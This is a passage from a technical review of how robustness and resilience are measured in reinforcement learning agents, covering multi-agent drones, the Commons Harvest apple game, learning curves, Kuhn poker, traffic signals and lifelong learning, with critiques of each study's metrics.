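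A team's robustness also affects its resilience score, because each team starts its recovery from the state it reached under disturbance. Suppose two teams of drones both return to their goal at one metre per step and earn 10 points per step, minus one for every metre they are from the goal. The disturbance pushes the first team 2 metres away and the second 6 metres away. Over the next ten steps, the first team loses 2 + 1 = 3 points and earns 97, while the second loses 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 points and earns 79. The second team gets a lower resilience score because it was less robust, even though both teams are equally good at recovering.

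This overlap could explain some of the correlation that Li and colleagues found between robustness and resilience. It also makes the score depend on how long the disturbance lasted before the restart, which they don't specify.

Researchers could separate the two properties by starting every team from the same set of states, taken from all the teams' disturbed runs, so that each team faces its own mistakes and those of the others. Policies with memory would also need a plausible history of observations for each state, because their actions depend partly on past observations. The original score would still be useful alongside this test, since an operator also wants to know how much reward a team will earn after a disturbance it handled badly.

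A single number can't describe all of this. A later benchmark, *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), reports several measures of resilience and finds that no method is best on all of them.

### How much tuning really helped

Li and colleagues found that, compared with the defaults, the best combination of hyperparameters for each task raised their teams' ordinary performance by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3% on average. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a hyperparameter had a larger effect than changing the algorithm.

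The reported gains are probably too high, because Li and colleagues measured them on the same tasks they used to choose the settings. For each task, they picked the combination with the best total for ordinary performance, robustness and resilience. Some combinations score best partly by luck, and they describe no separate tasks or seeds for checking the choice.

If 34 settings were equally good but each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10%, the highest-scoring setting would still appear about 21% better than average. A standard deviation of 10% is realistic with five seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that the 95% confidence interval for a final score extended about 22% of the mean in each direction with five seeds, although its tasks were different.

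Tuning separately for each task makes the problem worse. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that, with ten or fewer seeds, per-task tuning overstated performance several times as much as choosing one setting for all tasks. The effect can also be small. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) selects the best of many candidate learning programs and retests them. Their scores fell on 7 of 9 tasks, but by no more than 0.071 on the paper's fitness scale.

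The usual remedy is a second round of testing. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes choosing a setting with, say, 10 runs and then evaluating only that setting in 100 runs with new seeds. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu also recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, because settings can fit the tuning seeds too closely. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) goes further and argues that training and evaluation should ideally use different environments.

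Li and colleagues ran a partial check by applying their chosen settings to ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams that they hadn't used to select the settings. Ordinary performance rose by 89.4%, robustness by 65.8% and resilience by 83.0%. This is the best evidence that tuning helped, because luck in the original runs can't easily explain gains in newly trained teams. But the check used the same environments, so it doesn't show that the settings would work on a new task.

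The percentages themselves need care. Li and colleagues calculate the effect of a setting as

$$\frac{R_{new} - R_{default}}{R_{default} - R_{untrained}}$$

If an untrained team earns 10 points, the default team 12 and the tuned team 14, the improvement is 100%, although the return has risen by only 17%. The study's averages for the tuned teams probably use the same scale. The denominator is the default team's gain over the untrained team, so when the default team has learned very little, small changes produce very large percentages. In one task, a single hyperparameter changed robustness by 1,123%. Li and colleagues capped extreme values before averaging to reduce the influence of such cases.

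Their advice on individual settings is also uneven. They recommend early stopping, which in this study means saving the version of a team that had the highest total for ordinary performance, robustness and resilience at any point in training. The saved version can't have a lower total than the final one, so a significant improvement is almost guaranteed.

They also recommend turning off GAE, a common method for estimating how much better an action was than expected. This helped on their own tasks, but it reduced the score from 12,256 to 8,253 on a standard task in which several agents control the joints of a simulated four-legged robot.

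The evidence is stronger for the advice to use a higher learning rate for the critic, the network that predicts future rewards during training. The higher rate improved results both on its own and combined with other settings, and the advice agrees with theoretical work on how such algorithms converge.

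## Agents that share a renewable resource: one score for withstanding and recovering

Agents that share a resource can destroy it by taking too much, even though taking more earns each agent more in the short run. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, tested groups of these agents in an apple-picking game and combined robustness and resilience into a single score. The score is easy to calculate, but it depends on when the disturbance happens, and its rule for repeated disturbances can make a group seem to have adapted when it hasn't.

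### The apple game

The game, Commons Harvest, is part of Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of test environments for groups of agents. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. New apples are more likely to grow where other apples remain nearby, and a tree disappears permanently once the agents eat its last apple. In the usual version, seven agents share six trees. As *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the dilemma, agents must hold back to keep the apples from dying out, but each has reason to eat quickly in case the others don't hold back.

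Selfish agents usually fail this test. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), researchers already knew that such agents learn to over-harvest in the open version of the game. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) points out that the group can do well only if its members leave the last apple on each tree and drive off anyone who over-harvests.

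Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist and recover from events that threaten its joint welfare, and to transform in response to them. "Resist" corresponds to robustness and "recover" to resilience. "Transform" adds the idea that a group may handle the next disturbance better because of the last one.

### A score for one disturbance

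The method has four stages. In the first, the researchers choose variables that describe the group's welfare. They used the numbers of apples and living trees per agent, how equally the agents share the apples (based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality), and how hungry the group is. Higher values must mean greater welfare, so a hunger measure has to be reversed. For each variable, they record a performance curve P with the disturbance and a reference curve R without it.

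The second stage compares the two curves in two phases. The failure profile F covers the decline, from the onset of the disturbance at t_i to the lowest point at t_f. The recovery profile G covers the period from t_f to t_r:

$$F = \frac{\int_{t_i}^{t_f} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_i}^{t_f} R(t)\,dt}, \qquad G = \frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} R(t)\,dt}$$

A value of 1 means that the group did as well as in the reference run. *Resiliencia en sistemas multiagentes y la experiencia de un doctorado* (Chacon-Chamorro, 2025, slides) ends the recovery phase when the next disturbance starts, even if the group hasn't fully recovered. This avoids the search for a peak that made the power-grid agent's restoration times unreliable.

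A formula from Ayyub (2014), who proposed it for systems exposed to several hazards, then combines the two profiles. Δt_f and Δt_r are the lengths of the two phases:

$$J = \frac{t_i + F\,\Delta t_f + G\,\Delta t_r}{t_i + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}$$

Suppose a group has 60% of the reference run's apples during a 50-step decline and 80% during a 100-step recovery. If the disturbance begins at step 100, the score is

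$$J = \frac{100 + 0.6 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 100}{100 + 50 + 100} = \frac{210}{250} = 0.84$$

If it begins at step 400, the score is 510/550, or 0.93.

The group responds identically in both cases. Its score rises because t_i appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so every step before the disturbance counts as perfect performance. Without t_i, the score would be 0.73 in both cases. Including the time before the disturbance might make sense for a bridge, because years of trouble-free service are part of its record. In a simulator, the tester decides when the disturbance begins, so starting it later raises the score even though the agents perform no better.

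Without t_i, the thermostat's J is the familiar ratio of actual to expected area. Its F is 0.75 over 4 steps and its G is 0.825 over 8 steps, so J is 0.8. When the reference curve is flat, J doesn't depend on where the lowest point falls, so noise that moves this point doesn't change J. However, J mixes robustness with resilience. If both phases last equally long, a group with F = 0.9 and G = 0.5 gets the same J as one with F = 0.5 and G = 0.9, although the first held out well and then failed to recover, while the second did the opposite.

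### The rule for repeated disturbances

In the third stage, the researchers combine the scores from successive disturbances. For two scores, J₁ followed by J₂, the combined score is

$$\frac{J_1 + J_2}{2}\,\big(1 + J_2 - J_1\big)$$

They set negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The first factor is an ordinary average, and the second is a bonus for improving or a penalty for getting worse.

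A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets a combined score of 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, which is higher than either score. In the reverse order, the same scores give 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is lower than either. The combined score falls outside the range of the two scores whenever they are unequal and add up to more than 1, as they will for most groups that cope reasonably well. A combined score of 0.84 therefore doesn't mean that the group ever performed at that level.

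Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues chose the rule to reward groups that learn from disturbances, but it can also penalize a group that hasn't got worse. If the scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the first two combine to 0.84, and adding the third lowers the result to 0.79. The group handled the third disturbance as well as the second, but its third score counts as a decline because the rule compares it with the inflated 0.84.

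### Combining the four variables

The last stage uses the harmonic mean to combine the scores for the K variables:

$$J_{total} = \frac{K}{\frac{1}{J_1} + \frac{1}{J_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{J_K}}$$

A low score on one variable lowers the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary mean. If three variables score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0.3, the ordinary mean is 0.75 and the harmonic mean is 0.6. This suits the apple game, where equal shares are still a poor outcome if there are almost no apples to share.

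The four variables overlap, however. Apples grow on trees, so losing a tree lowers the counts of both and eventually makes the agents hungrier. Depletion therefore affects the total more than inequality does, although all four variables appear to count equally in the formula.

A group can also score well by being too cautious. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) found that some policies had high resilience scores but earned little because they preserved apples instead of eating them. This happened even though the study included consumption among its variables.

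### What happened when apples disappeared

In the 2024 study, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. They trained the first with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1.28 million steps. The second used the language model GPT-4, which received a text description of what each agent could see and had a memory of past events. The PPO agents moved at the same time, while the GPT-4 agents took turns, and a full set of turns made up a round.

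The first disturbance removed each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 but always left at least one apple on every tree. It couldn't eliminate a tree directly, so any later loss of trees came from how the agents harvested the remaining apples. The removals happened once (at step 250), twice (at steps 50 and 250) or three times (at steps 50, 250 and 400). For the language-model agents, rounds 5, 25 and 40 replaced steps 50, 250 and 400. The three probabilities and three schedules made nine scenarios, and each curve was an average of five runs.

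Scores generally fell as the removals became more severe or more frequent, and they fell more for the language-model agents. The trained agents generally scored higher. The researchers attribute this to training that exposed those agents to many different apple supplies, while the language-model agents had no such practice and did not seem to fully understand how harvesting depletes the trees.

Scores sometimes rose with more removals. At a removal probability of 0.3, the trained agents scored higher with three removals than with two, and the language-model agents did the same at 0.5. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute these results to transformation, meaning that a group improved its tolerance after earlier disturbances.

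### Adaptation or arithmetic

The formulas can produce the same pattern without any adaptation. Suppose a group always responds to a removal in the same way, with F = 0.4 for 50 steps and G = 0.5 for the next 100, and then returns to normal. Using the study's schedules and counting t_i from the start of the run, its scores would be:

| Removals at steps | Score for each removal | Combined score |
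|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 and 250 | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 50, 250 and 400 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.86 |

The combined score rises with each removal, although the group suffers the same damage each time. Later removals score higher because more steps come before them, and the combining rule adds a bonus for this apparent improvement. (The last figure would be 0.88 if the researchers combined neighbouring pairs first, then combined the results.) The effect would disappear if they measured time afresh for each disturbance, but the published formula uses the time of the incident. Since most of the study's scores fell with more removals, the real damage must usually have outweighed any such bonus.

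Learning is also an unlikely explanation for the trained agents. Their training was over and had not included removals, and the neural networks the researchers describe have no memory. An earlier removal could still affect these agents' later behavior by changing where they are and how many apples they see. The language-model agents did have a memory, so adaptation is more plausible for them.

Chance could also explain the gap, because each curve averages only five runs. In the 2026 study, the scores of individual runs had a standard deviation of about 0.4. If scores varied as much in the 2024 study, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.25, and a gap of 0.5 could be due to chance. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different versions of the game and the 2024 scores come from averaged curves.

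The trained agents' two unexpected results both involve the scenario with two removals at a probability of 0.3. The agents scored lower there than with two removals at 0.5, which adaptation to repeated removals can't explain, and lower than with three removals. A single unusually low value would account for both results. The language-model agents scored no higher with two removals at 0.5 than with two at 0.7 or three at 0.5, so one low value would account for those results too.

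The study's own schedules allow a better test. Every scenario has a removal at step 250, which is the first in some runs and the second in others, though its timing and probability can be the same. If groups learn from an earlier removal, F and G for the step-250 removal should be higher when it comes second. Publishing the separate scores, with more than five runs each, would show whether this happens.

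### Intruders who over-harvest

The second disturbance added two bots that ate apples unsustainably. In groups of trained agents, the bots arrived at step 100 and stayed for 25, 50 or 75 steps. In groups of language-model agents, they arrived in round 10, stayed for 5, 10 or 15 rounds, and moved only half the time, which the researchers intended as a comparable level of disruption.

Longer visits lowered the scores of both kinds of agent, but this time the language-model agents scored higher in all three scenarios. According to Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, the trained agents kept harvesting at the same rate after the bots left, while the number of apples in the language-model groups began to move back toward the reference curve. They suggest that the language-model agents adapted their strategies to the bots.

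The language-model agents' advantage may also come partly from the choice of reference run. The method compares each group with its own undisturbed behaviour, so a group that over-harvests anyway has less to lose. Suppose one group would have 40 apples without the bots and has 28 with them, while another would have 10 and has 8. The second group scores 0.8 and the first 0.7, although the first has more than three times as many apples left. The language-model agents did harvest quickly, so their reference level may have been low. The number of apples in each group's reference run would help to settle this.

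### Comparing people with language models

A follow-up study, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), changed the reference level for this reason. It compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. An over-harvesting bot was present throughout every run. Apples also disappeared one, two or three times, with the same three probabilities as before.

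People controlled their agents from a keyboard and, like the artificial agents, saw only the part of the game around them. When people could communicate, they sent ten-second voice messages, while the language-model agents sent texts of up to 50 words. Everyone played the nine scenarios in order, starting with the mildest. After each one, the language-model agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and stored the lessons in memory.

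Human groups scored higher than language-model groups across all the scenarios, and their scores stayed fairly stable as the removals became more severe. Communication helped people only slightly, but it raised the language-model agents' scores at every level of disruption. Their scores dropped sharply in the harder scenarios when they couldn't communicate, but only when removals were both frequent and severe if they could. People also left more apples and trees, probably because they avoided eating the last apples, while the language-model agents tended to eat them all.

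The researchers then gave people a harder version, with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps instead of 250. They didn't test the language-model agents on it, because those groups had been running out of apples before step 250. With communication, every human score was above 0.79. On average, about 25% of the maximum number of apples and 60% of the trees remained, with or without communication. A group can therefore score high and still lose much of the resource, because the score measures how close the group stays to its baseline, not how much it preserves.

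The main change in method was a shared baseline. For each variable, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues averaged five runs of each of the four kinds of group, took the median of each average curve over time, and used the median of those four medians as the baseline for all groups. This removes the advantage of a low reference level, but it also changes what the score means. Suppose removals reduce the human groups from 40 apples to 30 and the language-model groups from 20 to 15. Both keep 75% of their usual number, but against a shared baseline of 30, the human groups score 1.0 for this variable and the language-model groups score 0.5.

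People may therefore have scored higher partly because they harvest better in general. The results are good evidence that people maintained the group's welfare better under these conditions, but weaker evidence that they lost a smaller share of it when apples disappeared. Reporting each group's score against both its own reference run and the shared baseline would separate the effect of better harvesting from that of smaller proportional losses.

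A fixed baseline creates another problem because the number of apples changes over time even without removals. If apples are plentiful early in a run and scarce later, the same loss looks milder if it happens early.

The published formula for the profiles also differs in that it adds up the ratio P/R at every step instead of dividing one area by the other. The score then multiplies this sum by the length of the phase. This can't be right as printed, because a group that matches its baseline exactly, with a disturbance at step 100 and phases of 50 and 100 steps, would score 50.4 instead of 1. The researchers presumably used the average ratio in each phase, which equals the ratio of areas when the baseline is constant. The two can differ greatly when the baseline changes. For example, if R falls from 10 to 1 while P falls from 5 to 2, the ratio of areas is 0.64 but the average ratio is 1.25.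 The formulas in the 2025 paper also leave out the rule for repeated disturbances, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.

People played the scenarios in order of increasing difficulty, so they had more practice by the time they reached the harder ones. In the longer game without communication, human scores dropped noticeably only in the seventh scenario, the first with three removals, and rose again in the two harsher ones. The researchers suggest that people adapted as they played. That is plausible, but giving different groups the scenarios in different orders would be a better test.

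Equality, one of the welfare variables, may have counted against good behaviour. It fell slightly when groups could communicate, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think this happened because the players kept the over-harvesting bot away from the apples. Driving the bot off protects the trees but lowers the equality score if the bot counts as a member of the group.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how current language models would perform. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested only one agent built on planning, reflection and memory, though they argue that others may share its weaknesses.

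### Using the score to train agents

In the 2026 study, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used the resilience score to design a reward. They ranked 500 runs of randomly acting agents by the score and looked for a reward function that would give higher-ranked runs a higher total. They then trained new agents on a combination of this learned reward and the usual point per apple. In a small game with two agents, the new agents ate the last apple in only 13.2% of runs. Their resilience scores were significantly higher than those of agents trained with PPO on the usual reward, but not significantly different from those of agents trained with QMIX, another common algorithm.

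The researchers repeated the process in a larger game with four agents and three trees, testing each method in 50 runs:

| Measure | Learned and usual reward | Usual reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience score (± standard deviation) | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 0.814 ± 0.469 |
| Runs in which agents ate the last apple | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Average length of a run (steps) | 1,923 | 1,450 |

The new agents exhausted the apples about a quarter as often, but the difference in resilience scores was not statistically significant. An operator who relied on the score alone could have missed the improvement. This may be because the score compares each group with its own reference run, which has no disturbance. A group that often runs out of apples in the reference run can do badly under a disturbance and still stay close to its normal level.

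## Agents that keep learning after a disruption

Whenever the power-grid agent recovered, its policy stayed fixed. An agent that is still training can also recover by changing its policy, which may take hundreds of runs. Its performance curve has the same shape as the power-grid agent's, but the drop, times and losses mean different things.

### Recovery within a run and recovery by relearning

Suppose the thermostat's sensor reads four degrees too high and nobody repairs it. A thermostat with a fixed policy holds the room at 16 °C indefinitely and earns 6 points per step instead of 10. The reward still depends on the room's true temperature, so a thermostat that keeps learning can discover that it earns the most when the sensor reads 24 °C. After enough evenings, it earns 10 points per step again.

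The curve for this second kind of recovery plots the return of each whole run against the number of runs or training updates.

| Part of the curve | Fixed policy | Policy that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Reward lost at the worst step | Return lost by the worst version of the policy |
| Restoration time | Steps until the system is back to normal | Runs until the agent has relearned |
| Total loss | Reward lost within one run | Return lost over all the runs that relearning took |
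| Reference | The same policy without the disturbance | The same learner, trained equally long without the disturbance |

The last row matters because a learner usually improves over time. If an agent earned 100 points before the disturbance and would have reached 120 by now without it, getting back to 100 is only a partial recovery. How serious the loss is also depends on where the agent learns. In a simulator, 500 bad runs waste computing time, but on a real road network each one delays drivers.

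### The ordinary ups and downs of training

A learning curve also falls and rises when nobody disturbs the agent. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set the earlier standard for measuring these fluctuations. They measured dispersion with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results. They measured risk as the average of the worst cases, known as conditional value at risk:

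$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

VaR_α is the cutoff below which a share α of the results fall. With α = 5% and 100 results, the formula averages the five worst. Chan and colleagues applied both measures within a training run, across training runs and across repeated runs of the finished policy.

Within a training run, they looked for sudden drops between one evaluation and the next, and for slower declines from the best level so far. The second quantity is the drawdown:

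$$D_T = R_T - \max_{t<T} R_t$$

If the returns are 80, 100, 90, 60 and 95, the drawdown at the fourth evaluation is −40, although no single drop exceeds 30.

Drawdown risk measures the depth of a decline but can miss its length. Suppose two agents each fall 40 points below their peak during 100 evaluations, and one stays there for 5 evaluations while the other stays for 50. The average of the worst 5% is −40 for both, so a tester who wants to know about recovery also needs to measure restoration time. Chan and colleagues also warn that drawdown risk depends on how often the tester evaluates the agent, so comparisons require the same evaluation frequency.

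The reliability of training and the reliability of finished policies need separate tests. In experiments on simulated robot-control tasks, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. The finished policies of both were relatively unreliable.

### Twelve wins to eleven

In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, Zhang, Su and Li (2026) deliberately damaged an agent's learning and observed its recovery. They trained one agent with PPO and saved 23 copies of it, called checkpoints, at moments when it performed well. They continued training from each checkpoint while flipping the sign of the advantage estimate with a set probability. The advantage is how much better an action turned out than the agent expected, so flipping its sign teaches the agent to avoid actions that worked.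 They then stopped the flipping and continued training.

They measured the damage with two formulas:

$$\text{collapse depth} = R_{peak} - R_{min}, \qquad \text{collapse ratio} = \frac{R_{peak} - R_{min}}{R_{peak}}$$

R_peak is the highest return before the flipping, and R_min is the lowest return during it. An agent that falls from 200 points to 120 has a collapse depth of 80 and a ratio of 80/200, or 0.4. The study classes ratios below 0.3 as mild, those from 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate, and those above 0.5 as severe.

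These extremes can reflect ordinary noise, as the power-grid agent's recovery times can. If an undisturbed agent's returns fluctuate between 160 and 200, its ratio can reach 0.2. Eleven of the 23 collapses were mild, and some of those may have been little more than noise. The depth also excludes any further fall after the flipping stops, and the ratio is meaningless if the peak return is zero or negative.

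Zhang, Su and Li compared ordinary PPO with a version that lowers its learning rate when training looks unreliable. They describe this "self-doubt" as a response to erratic errors in the agent's predictions of reward. In the experiments, however, the controller cut the learning rate by 15% in response to a fall in the return. The experiments therefore don't test their claim that the method works even when the reward signal can't be trusted.

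| Collapse | Checkpoints | Self-doubt version had the better final return | Self-doubt version had the better recovery efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Moderate | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Severe | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 23 | 13 | 12 |

A score of 12 to 11 is no evidence that one method recovers better. If each comparison were a coin toss, the self-doubt version would win at least 12 of 23 half the time. It would have needed 17 wins to pass the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. The score doesn't show that the methods are equal either, since it is compatible with a true win rate from about 33% to 71%.

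Even that range is too narrow, because all 23 checkpoints come from a single training run and are not independent. Zhang, Su and Li see the clearest benefit in moderate collapses, but at least 6 wins out of 8 would happen by chance about 14% of the time, even before accounting for this being the best of three groups. They also report that deeper collapses went with larger improvements in recovery, but the correlations are 0.19 and 0.29, below the roughly 0.41 required for significance with 23 independent points.

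A count of wins also doesn't measure their size, and the paper gives no formula for recovery efficiency. The definition matters because the paper uses checkpoint 23 to illustrate how the self-doubt version begins to recover earlier, and later as an example of a collapse from which the agent never recovered. Both descriptions can be true if "begins to recover" means only that the return has started to rise.

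The design is useful because both methods start from identical agents. A third copy, trained from each checkpoint without flipped signs, would serve as the reference. Repeating the procedure on several independently trained agents would show whether the method helps.

### A poker player that loses the ability to bet

An agent can collapse even further because its opponent keeps learning. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play both sides of Kuhn poker. In this tiny game, each player puts in one chip, receives one of three cards, and may then pass or bet another chip. With perfect play, the first player loses about 0.056 chips per hand.

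After 10,000 hands, Kujur took away the first player's ability to bet or call. It could only check, then fold if the second player bet. After 15,000 hands he restored the missing actions. The averages over five seeds were:

| Phase | First player's reward per hand | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | −0.035 | −0.05 to −0.03 |
| Actions removed | −0.927 | −0.93 to −0.92 |
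| Actions restored | −0.025 | −0.06 to −0.01 |

The depth of the collapse depends almost entirely on the exploration rate used in training. The second player soon learns to bet every time and win a chip, but it still picks a random action 15% of the time in order to explore, so it fails to bet on 7.5% of hands. Those hands are decided by comparing cards, and the first player wins half of them. The first player's expected reward is therefore −0.925. The same calculation gives −0.975 for an exploration rate of 5% and −0.85 for a rate of 30%, and both match Kujur's results closely.

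Most of the loss came from learning after the removal. When Kujur froze the agent at the moment of removal, its reward fell only to −0.141. When the second player was a fixed near-perfect opponent, the reward fell to −0.228. A tester who used only fixed policies would have measured only a fraction of the loss. When the first player still had one real decision, whether to call or fold after a bet, its reward stayed at −0.065.

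Kujur reports that the reward recovered within four episodes, which is too few to confirm a return to −0.025. The agent wins or loses one or two chips on each hand, so the mean reward over even 20 hands (four from each seed) has a standard error of at least 0.2. A sample of that size can show little more than that the collapse is over.

The speed also suggests that the agent had little to relearn. It stores an estimated value for each action in a table, and the entries for betting don't change while it can't bet. The estimates for passing, however, fall very low, so the agent may prefer betting as soon as it is possible again. A first player who bets on every hand loses only 0.11 chips per hand against a second player who answers bets perfectly, so always betting would regain about nine-tenths of the lost reward without any new learning. Kujur cautions that a collapse may not be reversible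 in deeper neural networks, where further training could overwrite what the agent knew.

### Traffic signals that learn during road incidents

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) measured how blocked lanes affect the training of traffic-light agents. The experiments used a simulated 4×4 grid of junctions and four road networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt. Each episode covered an hour of traffic, with two random blockages per episode in the incident scenario.

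Their learning stability index is the average squared change in performance from one episode to the next. Performance I_t is the average travel time in seconds, and T is the number of episodes:

$$LSI = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(I_t - I_{t-1})^2$$

Despite the name, a higher value means less stable learning. The other main measure compares the areas under the learning curves with and without incidents:

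$$RAUC = \frac{AUC_{incidents} - AUC_{normal}}{AUC_{normal}}$$

Shorter travel times are better, so a positive value means that incidents made training worse. The table gives some of the results. IDQN and IPPO control each junction independently, MPLight shares one policy among junctions and accounts for the queues between them, and FMA2C adds regional managers that guide the junctions.

| Network | Method | LSI, normal | LSI, incidents | RAUC |
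|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | IDQN | 7.3 | 814.7 | 24.1% |
| 4×4 grid | FMA2C | 19.8 | 330.3 | 10.7% |
| Cologne corridor | IDQN | 7,775.7 | 114.4 | 65.4% |
| Cologne corridor | IPPO | 10,657.1 | 12,242.3 | −39.8% |
| Ingolstadt region | MPLight | 6,287.0 | 4,468.4 | −10.6% |

A policy that learned nothing could produce the rise from 7.3 to 814.7, so the rise does not establish a severe loss of stability. The blockages change from episode to episode, so travel times vary even if the agent behaves identically. Independent variation with a standard deviation of 20 seconds gives an index of about 800, as does a single jump of 285 seconds in 100 episodes. Running a frozen policy through the same incidents would show how much of the index comes from the traffic. Using the interquartile range of successive changes, as Chan and colleagues did, would at least limit the influence of a single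 jump.

The index can also improve while training gets worse. In the Cologne corridor, IDQN's index was far lower (better) with incidents than without them, but the area under its curve rose by 65%.

Negative area differences are equally misleading, because they can make incidents look helpful. MPLight's difference was −10.6%, even though its best ten consecutive episodes were slower with incidents (307 seconds, compared with 285). The difference was negative because MPLight's normal training had gone so badly. IPPO's −39.8% may be an error. Dividing its area with incidents by its 1,400 episodes gives an average travel time of 157 seconds, which is lower than the 190 seconds that the study reports for IPPO's best 100 episodes.

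Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing relearning in another experiment, in which they trained agents without incidents and then continued training with incidents. In the grid, IDQN's travel time jumped from about 150 seconds to nearly 400 and then gradually fell, with large swings. Travel times for MPLight and FMA2C jumped much less, by about 60 and 25 seconds, but got worse as training continued. In the Ingolstadt region, FMA2C kept improving and settled at about 303 seconds, compared with 334 seconds for a simple rule that gives the green light to the direction with the most approaching vehicles.

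Learning may have caused part of IDQN's jump. In a separate test without further training, incidents made IDQN's travel time in the grid 61% longer, or roughly 240 seconds. The comparison is imperfect because that test used the best policy from training, but it suggests that continued updates and exploration added to the delay. As in the poker study, testing a frozen copy of the agent helps separate the harm done by the disturbance from the harm done by learning.

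### Why a lifelong-learning programme dropped its recovery measure

*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to measure whether lifelong learning agents, which learn a series of tasks, get better at recovering. The work was part of a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. For the "performance recovery" measure, the researchers counted how much experience an agent needed to regain its previous level after each drop in performance, then took the slope of a straight line fitted to these recovery times. An agent with recovery times of 40, 30 and 20 has a slope of −10, meaning that it recovers faster each time.

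The slope doesn't measure how fast an agent recovers. An agent that always recovers in 5 units of experience has a slope of 0 and looks worse than the one that improves from 40 to 20. Baker and colleagues abandoned the measure for other reasons. It required scenarios that repeated tasks many times, noise made it hard to tell when an agent had recovered, and agents that never recovered had no recovery time to plot. Blackouts caused the same problem on the power grid.

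The measure doesn't seem to have caught on. The programme kept five others, which cover forgetting, transfer between tasks in both directions, and performance and learning speed compared with an agent trained on a single task. *L2Explorer* (2022), a test environment for lifelong learning, adopted those five. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022), which describes an agent for the strategy game StarCraft, also took its measures of forgetting, transfer and relative performance from the programme, but took no measure of recovery.

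Testers can also miss a drop if they evaluate an agent only after it has finished learning a task. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) found that several leading methods forget a substantial amount when they start a new task, then recover. Measuring restoration time therefore requires frequent evaluations during training.

Recovery times are also hard to compare if one agent faced a larger change than another. *CHIRPs* (Birkbeck, Sobey and colleagues, 2024) proposes measures that link a change in the environment to the resulting drop in performance. The researchers used these measures to build an agent that performed 48% better than the next best method on one benchmark. A tester could use the same measures to choose changes of similar severity.

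### The same return from a different policy

An agent may regain its return with a policy that fails under other conditions. When someone repairs the thermostat's sensor, the relearned policy still keeps the reading at 24 °C, which is now the room's true temperature. Until it learns again, the thermostat earns 6 points per step instead of the 10 it would have earned with the original policy.

The poker player that bets on every hand has a similar weakness. It loses 0.11 chips per hand to an opponent that answers bets perfectly but never adapts to it, and can lose 0.33 to one that exploits its habit. A perfect first player loses no more than 0.056 to anyone. Kujur measured this kind of weakness as exploitability, the amount the best possible opponent could win, averaged over the two seats. In Leduc, a larger poker game, exploitability was already 1.63 before he removed any actions and rose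 to 1.93 afterwards. He reports no exploitability for the recovered agent in Kuhn poker, so we can't tell from its reward of −0.025 whether it was as hard to beat as before.

Nguyen and colleagues found a real example of the thermostat's problem, although their agents trained with incidents from the start. On a clear grid, IDQN agents trained without incidents did 5.6% better than Max-pressure, a fixed rule based on queue lengths, while those trained with incidents did 57% worse. Training with incidents didn't reliably prepare agents for new ones either, since in many cases the agents trained on clear roads did better when blockages appeared.

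A tester should therefore freeze a copy of the relearned policy and repeat the robustness tests run on the original policy, using the same seeds. The tests should include the conditions from before the disturbance, because an accurate sensor is now a disturbance for the relearned thermostat.

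## Household and computer-use agents driven by language models

A language-model agent receives its task in words, such as "bring the cup to the dining table", and writes its next action as text, often after some reasoning. The model first learned to predict text and may never have received a reward for this kind of task. Its weights stay fixed during a run, like the power-grid agent's policy, but before each action it rereads its earlier observations and actions. It can therefore correct itself without further training, for example by searching the living room after finding no cup in the kitchen.

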